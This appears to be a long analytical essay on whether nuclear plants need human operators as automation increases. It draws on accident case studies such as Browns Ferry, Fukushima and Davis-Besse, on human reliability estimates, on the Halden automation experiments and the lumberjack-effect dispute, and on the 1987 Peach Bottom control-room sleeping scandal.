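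Nearly four hours after the first fire, the crew tried to reset the generator's protective relays without checking that the original fault had cleared. The reset sent power back into damaged equipment and started a second fire. The NRC later rated the plant's failures in seal training and in following procedures as "white", one step above its lowest level of significance, according to Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC*.

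Simple automation would have helped at Robinson. An interlock could have blocked the reset while the fault signal was still present, and another device could have closed the steam valves when the reactor cooled too quickly. But two of the crew's problems, the closed valve and the failed switch between tanks, were faults in equipment that was already automatic, and people had to correct both. A third licensed operator might have noticed them sooner, but he spent about the first half hour on the fire procedure. The two operators at the controls told the NRC they had missed having him there to check the panels.

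### Browns Ferry, Forsmark and Fukushima Daini

The Browns Ferry fire began on 22 March 1975, when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks around some cables. The flame lit the foam seal, and the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. In the control room, emergency pumps started for no apparent reason, and indicator lights brightened, dimmed and went out. The operators waited some minutes before scramming reactor 1 by hand. The reactor then lost all its emergency core cooling systems.

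A small pump that normally served the control rods could still push water into the reactor, but not enough. The operators opened the relief valves they could still control, which lowered the pressure until ordinary pumps from the steam system could supply more. The water level fell to about four feet above the fuel before rising again. That evening the crew lost control of the relief valves for several hours, and the small pump kept the fuel covered until they regained control.

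More automation would have done little for reactor 1, because the fire had burned the cables that carried its signals and power. The false starts show that an automatic system might also have acted on bad information. Running the cables for redundant systems along separate, fireproof routes would have helped much more, and the crew's improvisation mattered because the plant lacked that protection. The NRC later tightened its fire rules to require better separation.

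Some accounts treat the incident at Forsmark 1 in Sweden as another case of operators preventing an accident. On 25 July 2006 a short circuit outside the plant sent a surge into its electrical system that knocked out two of the four battery-backed supplies. Two of the four diesel generators started but failed to connect. According to Sweden's nuclear training centre, KSU (2007), the control room lost many of its readings, including, for half the control rods, the signals showing whether they were inserted. The crew looked at the neutron detectors instead and correctly concluded that the reactor had shut down. They worked through their emergency procedures and after 22 minutes connected the two generators by hand.

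The two working sets of pumps started automatically and kept the core sufficiently cooled throughout. The water never fell below 1.9 metres above the fuel. Swedish plants also have a 30-minute rule, so the design did not require the operators to act as soon as they did. Their actions restored a safety margin, but the core had not been about to melt. The regulator preliminarily concluded that the operators had handled the situation correctly, according to Modern Power Systems.

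The two generators should have connected by themselves. In 2005 the plant had installed protection equipment that worked only if technicians wired the three electrical phases in the right order. The technicians wired them in the wrong order, and the tests afterwards did not reveal the mistake. KSU thinks two of the battery supplies kept working because of small differences in their circuits. If they had failed too, the crew would have had to restore power with very few readings. The regulator made secure control-room displays a condition of restarting the plant, according to the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006).

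Fukushima Daini, a Japanese plant with four boiling water reactors, is a better example of operators stopping an accident. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the seawater pumps that removed decay heat from three of the reactors. The plant still had one power line from the grid, so the control rooms had lights and instruments. Operators kept the cores covered, first with steam-driven pumps and then with a system that normally supplied water for other uses.

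This gained time, but heat was building up in the containment buildings. About 200 people spent more than a day laying roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to bring power to the seawater pumps, and replaced flooded motors. They planned to restore cooling to reactor 2 first, then switched to reactor 1 when its pressure rose faster. By 15 March all four reactors were in cold shutdown.

An automatic plant could have scrammed the reactors, started the steam-driven pumps and calculated which reactor was closest to trouble, but it could not have laid the cable. Placing the pumps and motors in watertight buildings would have made most of the work unnecessary.

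### Davis-Besse and the isolation condenser

In 1985, an operator at Davis-Besse pressed the wrong buttons while trying to start emergency feedwater before the automatic system did. His training had taught him to trip by hand any system he expected to trip automatically. He had almost nothing to gain, because the automatic signal for one steam generator had come four seconds before he pressed them and the signal for the other came five seconds after, according to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985). The panel had five identical pairs of buttons at knee height, and the pair he pressed signalled that both steam generators had broken steam lines. That signal took priority, so the feedwater valves closed.

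The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but nobody in the control room could reopen the valves or restart the tripped pumps. Four unlicensed operators had to do that by hand. The assistant shift supervisor went to start a smaller electric pump, which the plant had taken out of service that January. He opened four valves and replaced the pump's fuses in about four minutes, a job that took others 15 to 20 minutes.

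The recovery also involved some luck. The operator who closed the block valve thought the relief valve had already shut. He closed the block valve as a precaution, without checking the monitor that would have shown the relief valve was stuck open.

If nobody had touched the buttons, the feedwater valves would probably have stayed open, although the pumps might still have failed. Once the valves had jammed and the pumps had stopped, an automatic plant with the same equipment would have had no feedwater until someone went downstairs. It could have injected water straight into the reactor, the drastic option that the shift supervisor put off. The plant also had an earlier chance to prevent the event. A false signal had closed the main steam valves, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argues in UCS (2005) that the plant should have fixed the new pressure instrument that caused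 it instead of tolerating the instrument's false alarms.

Reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, which cool steam from the reactor into water and return the water by gravity, without pumps. They started automatically after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. The reactor then cooled faster than its procedures allowed, so the operators shut both off and began using one intermittently. Both were off when the tsunami arrived a few minutes later and flooded the plant's power supplies.

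The operators could no longer see whether the condenser valves were open. The loss of power had also triggered a signal to close them, which was designed to isolate the condensers if a pipe broke. Nobody on the crew had used the condensers in a real event. When some indicator lights came back at about 6:18 p.m., the operators opened the valves, but they closed them a few minutes later because they feared that the tank had run dry. The plant's emergency managers still believed the condenser was working. The core began to melt that evening.

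An automatic controller without the cooling limit would have left the condensers running until the tsunami. This might have delayed the melting, but the loss of power could have closed the valves anyway, and investigators could not determine how far the valves inside the containment had moved. A controller with the limit would have turned the condensers on and off much as the crew did. After the flood, the automation had no power, and only people could have reopened the valves. The crew tried, but did not understand the system well enough to keep the valves open.

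### Giving a crew a failure rate

Engineers who estimate a plant's accident risk have to include its operators. In a method called human reliability analysis, they list the actions that could stop each accident, estimate the chance that the crew will fail at each action, and combine these figures with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

The NRC's SPAR-H method starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a crew fails to diagnose a problem, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it diagnoses the problem correctly but carries out the action wrongly. The analyst multiplies these figures to allow for conditions such as time, stress and training. High stress doubles both figures, and poor work practices double the first and multiply the second by five. Under both conditions, the chance of failure is 0.01 × 2 × 2 + 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.05, or 1 in 20.

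The NRC used the same two conditions when it analysed the Robinson fire. Its analysts first assumed a complete loss of seal cooling, then added a recovery action because the crew had kept the seals cool. They allowed 20 minutes before the seals would be damaged, and estimated the chance of core damage at 0.000042, or about 1 in 24,000. The most likely path to core damage was a seal leak followed by the crew's failure to switch the emergency pumps to water collected at the bottom of the containment building.

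A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the crew's recovery. Suppose the crew has a 1 in 20 chance of failing to restore seal cooling, the overheated seals have a 1 in 5 chance of leaking badly, and the crew has a 1 in 250 chance of failing to switch the pumps. The last two figures are assumptions chosen to bring the total close to the NRC's.

| Assumption about restoring seal cooling | Chance of core damage |
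| --- | --- |
| Crew fails 1 time in 20 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Nobody tries | 1 in 1,250 |
| Crew fails 1 time in 20, and a crew that fails has a 1 in 7 chance of also failing to switch the pumps | 1 in 700 |
| An independent machine fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1.25 million |

Removing the recovery makes core damage 20 times as likely. A good automatic device would reduce the risk much further, but only if the original fault did not disable it. At Robinson, the electrical fault led the seal-cooling valve to close. The third row matters because the same people perform both actions, and a crew that has misunderstood the first problem is more likely to misunderstand the next.

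In analyses of pressurized water reactors, switching the pumps to recirculated water accounted for an average of 6% of the estimated core damage risk. SE Goldmine's *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, an earlier version of the Idaho study, reports that in some cases a single human action was involved in as much as 40% of the risk.

These estimates are uncertain. Kim, Kim and colleagues compared two methods on the same type of reactor in *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis* and found that the methods can give different error probabilities for the same scenario. Analysts also tend to model crews failing to take useful actions and seldom model them taking harmful ones, such as resetting the relays at Robinson or turning down the pumps at Three Mile Island. According to the NEA's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause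 Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2022), many analyses leave out links between human errors that are made before an accident starts and affect several pieces of equipment at once. Risk models may therefore understate the harm that people do inside and outside the control room.

### Hindsight about people and equipment

People who read an accident report know which alarm mattered, but the crew didn't know and had dozens of others to deal with. Investigators who blame the operators can therefore miss causes that are easier to fix. At Robinson, for example, the crew was slow to find a closed valve partly because they had learned in the simulator that it would stay open.

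The plants that operators are admired for saving had defects that helped make the rescues necessary. Redundant cables at Browns Ferry ran close together, important motors at Daini stood where a tsunami could reach them, and Davis-Besse had valves that jammed. Critics can reasonably argue that fixing such defects protects the public better than relying on an ingenious crew. But these defects, too, are more obvious in hindsight. Owners can fix only the ones they know about, so someone still has to deal with the rest.

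These cases are clearer evidence for keeping capable people at the plant than for keeping a fixed number of licensed operators at the controls. At Davis-Besse and Daini, much of the decisive work was physical work outside the control room, and many of the people who did it had no operator's licence. Browns Ferry is the best argument for a skilled control-room crew, because the operators there found an unplanned way to cool the core with the few controls that still worked.

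After Fukushima, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, which workers would have to move into place and connect during an accident. This programme, one of the largest US safety programmes of the past fifteen years, gave people more to do in an emergency.

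## Whether more automation weakens the operator

If operators are there mainly to handle events that nobody foresaw, they must stay able to handle them while machines do most of the work in between. Psychologists have long doubted that people can do this. Experiments, mostly with students, have found that the more a machine does, the worse people tend to perform when it fails. The few experiments with licensed nuclear operators have not clearly shown this effect, but they were too small and short to rule it out.

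If automation weakens operators, that is a reason to leave them some manual work, but also to doubt that the crew of a highly automated plant is an effective backup.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that the designers can't automate. These tasks tend to be difficult, and the operators get less practice for them.

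Automation weakens operators partly by reducing their manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and sets the reading swinging. Someone who has watched an automatic system for years may have become inexperienced again. He is also likely to take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, so if the water level swings, he can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or his own corrections.

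Operators can lose knowledge too. People find it harder to recall what they seldom use, and they learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, and one who suddenly has to take over from a machine has little time to build it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

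Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a feedwater pipe starts to leak and an automatic valve opens a little wider to keep the steam generator full. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then falls quickly. An operator working the valve by hand would probably have noticed that they had to keep opening it.

Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurized water reactor, need a reliable automatic response. For slower events, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get so little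 practice on the real plant.

US plants already follow some of this advice, for example in their annual practice at controlling feedwater by hand.

### Workload, awareness and skill

Workload, one of three things researchers usually measure, is the effort a task demands compared with what the person can give. The most common measure is a questionnaire from NASA, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. A crew with a high score may still be doing well, because performance may hold up as workload rises and then collapse. Very low workload can make people inattentive.

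Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. At the Halden laboratory in Norway, researchers measured it by freezing the simulator and asking 18 multiple-choice questions about the recent past and the near future, such as whether the pressure in the pressurizer had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They compared the answers with the simulator's records. Their scoring took account of false alarms, so an operator couldn't do well by claiming that everything was changing.

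Manual skill is how quickly, accurately and smoothly someone can control the process without automation. Experimenters typically test it by making the automation fail without warning, then comparing people who had a lot of automation with people who had less. A poor result can mean that someone has forgotten how to do the task, or only that they weren't following it closely when the automation failed. Inattention is almost always the explanation in an experiment that lasts an hour or two.

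### The lumberjack effect

Researchers rank automatic systems by how much they do. A system may gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it may do each partly or completely. If a water-level sensor fails, for example, one system might highlight the odd reading, another might report that the sensor is broken, a third might recommend switching to a spare, and a fourth might make the switch itself.

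The best-known summary of this research is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. It found that more automation went with better performance and lower workload while the system worked, but with poorer situation awareness and, after the system failed, worse performance. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

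The meta-analysis measured the relationship between automation and performance on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relationship. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across sixteen experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a failure, across only nine. Of those nine, five found that more automation made performance after a failure worse, and the other four found little effect or a slight benefit. Only one of the nine tested working professionals, in this case air traffic controllers, and it found no effect.

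The harm seemed much greater when the automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. For that change, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90. This is the meta-analysis's most useful result for designers, but it comes from only two experiments.

According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), people who take over from failed automation can be slower or less accurate than people who never had its help, and researchers mainly attribute this to poorer situation awareness.

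Even a large lumberjack effect would not necessarily make manual control safer. Suppose a crew that does a task by hand gets it wrong 1 time in 100, and a machine gets it wrong 1 time in 1,000. When the machine fails, a practised crew fails to recover 1 time in 20, and a crew that has lost practice fails 1 time in 5. These figures are invented, but they show how the trade-off works:

| Arrangement | How often the task goes wrong |
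| --- | --- |
| Crew working by hand | 1 in 100 |
| Machine, with an unpractised crew as backup | 1 in 5,000 |
| Machine, with a practised crew as backup | 1 in 20,000 |

When operators lose practice, the automated plant becomes four times as likely to fail, but it is still 50 times as reliable as the manual one. In an event the designers did not foresee, however, the machine may be almost certain to fail. The plant's risk of failure is then close to the crew's failure rate, which is 1 in 5 for out-of-practice operators, up from 1 in 20. The lumberjack effect would therefore do the most damage in unforeseen events, which are the best reason for keeping operators.

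### Licensed operators at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has tested licensed operators in a full-scale control-room simulator for decades. Some of its researchers have studied whether operators cope better with faulty automation if they can see what it is doing. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Ann Britt Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments in which licensed operators faced two kinds of automation malfunction. Some displays described the automatic system's activity in words and graphics, while others left operators to infer it from the state of the plant.

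*The quality of human-automation cooperation in human-system interface for nuclear power plants* (Skjerve and Skraaning, 2004) reports two experiments with an explicit display. The first found no clear difference in how well the operators and the automation performed together, and showed that the display needed changes. The display did make a clear difference in the second experiment. The results suggest that the harm from automation depends on the display as well as on how much the machine does. German designers had come to a similar view when they added special screens to explain their limitation systems.

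*Levels of Automation and User Control* (2008) reports interviews with seven turbine operators from the Oskarshamn 3 nuclear plant in Sweden, conducted during their annual simulator training. The operators found it harder to follow what the system was doing when more of the work was automated. Many preferred a mode in which the system carried out one step at a time, much as the startup sequences at Japan's advanced boiling water reactors pause for approval.

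In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Halden report that they looked for the lumberjack effect in four older experiments and did not find the pattern they expected.

In a 2009 experiment, automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while the operators watched and helped when equipment failed. The researchers looked for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing, using awareness scores, task performance, video, interviews, and a button that a plant expert pressed when a crew seemed out of touch. They found 17 probable cases. After specialists examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the experiment varied the displays, staffing and difficulty, not the amount of automation, so it can't show whether the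 same crews would have done better with less automation.

A 2002 experiment on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF varied the amount of automation. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and the amount of automation had no measurable effect on their workload, situation awareness, or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the computerized procedures. The sample was also very small, so the results are only weak evidence that automation has no effect on these measures.

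The best of the four was a second experiment from 2002, at Halden. Eight crews of licensed operators ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system, and a valve failed to close during the tests. A computer helped with the procedure at one of four levels, from leaving the work to the operators to doing much of it itself. More automation did not measurably change the operators' response time, task performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness. But the operators reported more trouble staying involved as the computer did more, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

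Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment gave somewhat stronger evidence for the lumberjack effect than against it, although the evidence for it depends on what operators said about themselves. The paper reports an effect size of 0.20 for the operators' ratings, which support the lumberjack effect, and 0.30 for situation awareness, which counts against it, but the two figures are not comparable. The 0.20 is the share of the variation in ratings that was associated with the level of automation, after the analysis set aside variation from other known causes. The 0.30 comes from a test for a steady rise across the four levels of automation. The calculation used for the ratings would give about 0.11 for situation awareness.

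### The dispute over the Halden result

Jamieson and Skraaning published the second experiment in the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test of the model.

The critics' main objection to the study, which is hard to answer, was that the automation never failed. A valve stuck, but the computer kept working, and a working computer may well help operators deal with such a fault. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to make the computer stop, skip a step or recommend the wrong one.

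They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking operators how important various measurements were, not what the measurements were doing. The crew at Three Mile Island would probably have done well on a question about the importance of the relief valve, even though they wrongly believed it was shut. Jamieson and Skraaning had expected some criticism of the measure and defended it by noting that it had detected differences between scenarios in another Halden experiment.

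The article had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. It treated the task-performance result as performance after a failure, but Jamieson and Skraaning had listed that result under routine performance in an earlier table. It is therefore uncertain which half of the lumberjack effect they were testing.

With only eight crews, a real effect could also go unnoticed. Even if automation made no difference, chance alone would make at least six of the eight crews do worse with more of it about one time in seven. So an effect would have to appear in nearly every crew before anyone could be confident of it.

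Jamieson and Skraaning make a broader case in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, citing five experiments that used professionals or military personnel instead of students and found little sign of a trade-off. But only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people performed after the automation failed, so the five results mostly show how little anyone has tested. Their objection to basing control room design on results from students with a few hours' training is stronger. Wickens and colleagues accept that too few studies had used real operators, and consider the question open.

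Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank a real plant's automation from less to more. For a 1998 Halden experiment, specialists had classified six scenarios as high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce these classifications by counting how often and how long the automatic devices acted, but they could get almost any classification depending on the formula. It is unclear, for example, whether a controller that makes small adjustments for an hour is more automation than a protection system that acts once and shuts down the reactor. They point out that several airlines had similar trouble and gave up rigid definitions of automation levels for their pilots.

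This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general rule about how much to automate. It is less of a problem for an experiment in which one computer does either more or less of one procedure, because it is then obvious which condition is more automated.

### A smaller crew with more automation

Owners may hope that more automation will let them run a plant with fewer people. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) tested automation and smaller crews together. Eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland each went through five simulated accidents lasting one to two and a half hours. Some accidents had clear symptoms and a matching procedure, while others were confusing, such as a leak that also damaged the instruments.

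Four crews used Loviisa's own training simulator, which has a conventional control room. The other four went to Halden and used a simulator of an advanced plant with a compact control room, a shared overview screen and more automation. Operators there also had more time, because the simulated plant's steam generators took about twice as long to boil dry. At each site, half the crews had four people. The rest had three at Loviisa and two at Halden.

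| Control room and crew | Experts' rating of the crew | Situation awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional, four people | About average | Fell during the upset, then recovered |
| Conventional, three people | Lowest | Fell and did not recover |
| Advanced, four people | About average | Fell furthest, nearly to the level of guessing, then recovered |
| Advanced, two people | Highest, by a small margin | Fell during the upset, then recovered |

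Large and small crews completed the critical tasks about equally well. The small crews dropped work that seemed less urgent and did worse at cooling the plant down and stabilizing it afterwards. They also reported more workload, and most of the extra fell on the supervisor. In the two-person crews, the supervisor also worked as an operator and had the highest workload of anyone. Both supervisors who did both jobs were uneasy about it. They found it hard to keep an overview while working the controls and talking to the authorities, and sometimes one was alone in the control room while his colleague went to check something.

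The crews in the advanced control room performed better than those in the conventional one but reported a higher workload, even though automation is supposed to reduce workload. The operators said the unfamiliar automated systems had created extra work for them. They had spent about two and a half days learning the new control room, compared with years in their own, so some of the extra workload might have disappeared with practice.

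These results are suggestive at best. Only two crews were tested for each combination of control room and crew size, so one unusually good crew could have changed the outcome. Hallbert and colleagues also discussed differences that had up to a 20% chance of arising by luck. They reasoned, sensibly, that overlooking a real difference between crews would be as bad as reporting a false one. But at that threshold, ten comparisons with no real differences would produce about two false findings. The advanced plant also differed from the conventional one in layout, displays, automation and speed all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

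The study supports matching the crew to the control room more strongly than it supports any particular number of people. It also provides only weak support for removing the two licensed people whom US plants keep in reserve, because Halden's two-person crews had no reserve and sometimes left a supervisor alone in the control room.

### Advice from a computer

A computer can affect operators' skills even if it only gives advice. Bainbridge expected operators who followed a computer's advice to react more slowly and act less smoothly than those who had worked out the steps themselves. Operators who followed advice would also get no practice in working out the steps. Bainbridge added that if operators only carry out instructions, the computer might as well operate the equipment directly.

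Her argument applies to assistants built on language models. The crew still decides what to do when an assistant finds the right page of a procedure, but an assistant that recommends an action takes over that choice. The 2014 meta-analysis found the greatest harm when automation took over this step. A wrong recommendation may also be harder to notice than a computer that has stopped working, because it can sound plausible and the crew may have no reason to check it.

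A useful test would compare licensed crews working with and without the assistant, and would include cases in which its advice was convincing but wrong. If the assistant were always right, the experiment would have the same weakness as the one at Halden.

Automation could also be designed like the computers in France's N4 plants, which check the operator's choices instead of making them, so the operator still practises making decisions. A language model could do the same, but crews would learn to ignore it if it gave too many false warnings.

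### What a short experiment can't show

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with skills people lose over years, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure this loss. The operators who came to Halden had learned to run ordinary plants and went on practising at home. A few days with an automated simulator would not have made them forget. Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from manual control, and that the next generation would not have them.

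Operators in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so they arrive alert, and the fault comes within an hour or so. On a real shift it might come after months without incident, and keeping a crew attentive for that long is a separate problem. Experimenters choose the faults too, so they can test how crews handle a confusing event but not one that nobody has imagined. Halden's researchers have at least moved closer to this question. The simulator studies that IFE (2024), the institute that runs the laboratory, listed for a meeting in May 2025 included one on how crews adapt their decisions in emergencies.

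A proper test of skill loss would follow the operators of a highly automated plant for several years. Researchers would switch off the automation in the simulator at intervals, without warning, and compare the results with those of similar operators who regularly did the work by hand. US utilities already have some of the data they would need, because their operators take a simulator test every year. But the operators prepare for those tests, so the scores don't measure how much they would forget without practice.

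## Whether a crew can stay alert: Peach Bottom, 1987

On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping in the control room. Both reactors stayed off for more than two years. The sleeping had not led to an accident, but it cast doubt on the main reason for keeping a crew, which was that operators could respond to unforeseen problems. Some people blame the job of watching a plant that mostly runs itself, and others blame the company's managers.

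### The tip and the shutdown order

Peach Bottom has two boiling water reactors that share a control room. Late in 1986 its owner, Philadelphia Electric, hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and put them on shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when nothing changed they went to the NRC, whose regional office received the information on 24 March 1987.

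NRC inspectors began watching the control room almost continuously the next day. On 31 March the agency ordered the company to shut down reactor 3 within 36 hours; reactor 2 was already off for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties over at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and plant managers either knew or should have known.

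The company's investigators then interviewed operators, engineers, clerks and cleaners. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, one occasion when only one person was in the control room with the reactors at power, and another when everyone there was asleep. Some of these allegations may have come from a single witness, and the company did not write a report analysing them. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that operators had also left the control-room area unattended at times. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported NRC testimony that three of the four control-room staff were asleep at once on at least two occasions.

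### Three years of warnings

Inspectors had known for years that Peach Bottom was badly run, but only once had they reported an operator who seemed to be asleep.

| Date | Who | What they found | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1984 | INPO | Declining performance; supervisors unwilling to correct staff | INPO warned the chief executive |
| June 1985 | NRC | An operator apparently asleep at night | A meeting with the company, but no penalty |
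| December 1985 | INPO | "Unacceptably low" standards | Lowest grade, 5 out of 5 |
| June 1986 | NRC | Complacency; control rods withdrawn in the wrong order | $200,000 penalty |
| October 1986 | INPO | Some improvement, but many events due to poor supervision | Grade improved to 4 |

In June 1985, the operator at reactor 3's panel was sitting with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. He said he was only pretending to be asleep to fool the inspector. *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987) records that the NRC took no enforcement action. INPO raised the plant's grade around the start of the five months of sleeping that the NRC later documented.

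The sleeping stayed hidden partly because people who should have reported it were taking part. The NRC concluded that they included shift superintendents, the senior person on each shift. Witnesses said operators also kept outsiders away, barring a General Electric engineer from the area around the controls and throwing a quality inspector out of the room, then laughing about it. Even a welcome visitor might have seen little, because a drowsy operator can sit up when the door opens. The NRC had three resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, when most sites with two reactors had two, but it still needed a tip to discover the sleeping.

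Senior managers often didn't hear about problems, and they denied the ones they did hear about. In September 1987 the company's chief operating officer told INPO's president, Zack Pate, that an outside consulting firm had found the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had told the company so weeks earlier.

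Pate described this in a letter to the company's directors in January 1988, and asked the company to show it to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. He called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". But he warned that operators would see themselves as scapegoats, because shift staff and plant managers had lost their jobs and nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible.

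### New managers, fines and the restart

The company's top management changed within months. In February the company borrowed Corbin McNeill from a New Jersey utility to run its nuclear operations, and in March it hired him. Joseph Paquette became president the same month and was due to succeed the chairman, James Everett, in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

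In August 1988 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million penalty, the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. One *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988) went to a shift supervisor who had admitted to some of the inattention. The NRC proposed the minimum fine for him, partly because he had been a supervisor only briefly.

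The NRC considered revoking operators' licences but decided against it because the remaining operators had been candid, had completed retraining and knew the plant well, and because managers shared the blame. The company had already removed the shift superintendents. The NRC also barred three former managers from working in certain nuclear jobs without its approval.

The company paid the $1.25 million in September without accepting all the charges. Paquette (1988) explained in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Units 2 and 3* that a dispute would have distracted the company's staff from restarting the plant. The shutdown cost far more than the fine, about $250 million, mainly for replacement power and work on the plant.

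The NRC's commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to allow a restart. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Nuclear Regulation* that the agency had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after such a shutdown. Reactor 2 returned to service in May and reactor 3 in December.

### The case against the task

Those who blame the task cite research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. He had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. In later studies, people often rated this kind of watching as hard and stressful, although they seemed to be doing very little.

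Staying alert is harder at night, because the urge to sleep is strongest in the hours before dawn and night workers usually sleep badly during the day. In a study published in 1989, the Swedish researcher Lars Torsvall and his colleagues fitted 25 paper-mill workers with portable brain-wave recorders and found that about a fifth fell asleep at some point during the night shift.

On the night of 29 March, two days before the shutdown order, an NRC inspector at Peach Bottom was sitting beside reactor 3's panel, watching the operators. At around 5 a.m. his eyes began to droop, though he had been at the plant for only a few days and had good reason to stay awake. Gutierrez (1987), an NRC lawyer, recorded in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* a second-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake an inspector. The NRC's investigators did not substantiate this,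 but concluded that the inspector had been "in danger of inadvertently falling asleep".

A control room should be easier to monitor than Mackworth's dial, because operators talk to each other, take readings and run tests, and alarms draw their attention to most faults. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how quickly a crew stops noticing things. However, Mackworth did not test his subjects at the end of a night shift, when operators may be less alert.

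### The case against the managers

Operators also had to watch about a hundred other US reactors through the night, and the NRC shut down none of those reactors over operators sleeping on duty. This suggests that the task alone did not cause the sleeping at Peach Bottom. But the NRC had missed months of sleeping there until insiders reported it, so it may have missed some at other plants.

The details of the misconduct are better evidence against the managers. A witness saw a radioactive-waste operator asleep on a table under a coat, and unlicensed operators reportedly covered the windows of their hut and locked themselves in to sleep. Fatigue is a poor explanation for this behavior, though it can explain an operator nodding off at 5 a.m.

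Managers had also made fatigue more likely. The plant had too few licensed operators, so many worked a lot of overtime, and they saw little chance of getting off shift work, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Their shifts rotated backwards, from nights to evenings to days. Most people find it easier to move their bedtime later than earlier, so rotating from days to evenings to nights is usually less tiring.

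The two explanations overlap. Staying awake beside a quiet panel is hard, but managers decide how many people share the work, how many hours they work each week, and what happens when someone gets drowsy. The NRC inspector had been told to leave the room if he became tired, and he had a partner to cover for him. He went to an office for about half an hour and came back alert. The operators had too few colleagues to take breaks like that.

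The restart was a rough test of the two views. Of the 39 control-room operators in April 1989, 24 had worked there at the time of the shutdown, and they still had to watch the same two reactors. The company had replaced most of the managers, put an engineer with a senior operator's licence in charge of each shift, reversed the shift rotation and swapped the high-backed chairs for less comfortable ones. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC had limited operators to 60 hours a week.

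No similar scandal in Peach Bottom's control room has come to light since. This supports the view that a crew can stay alert, although the changes addressed fatigue as well as discipline, and the operators knew the NRC was watching them closely.

### Later cases

In 2007, a New York television station broadcast videos of security guards sleeping at Peach Bottom. Exelon, which then owned the plant, dismissed the guards' employer, Wackenhut, according to a letter from the campaign group POGO (2007) to the NRC's chairman. A former employee had warned an NRC inspector that March. The agency responded with inspections and a bulletin to plants on keeping guards attentive, according to Klein (2008). In 2008, it also proposed a $130,000 fine over guards who had slept at Turkey Point in Florida.

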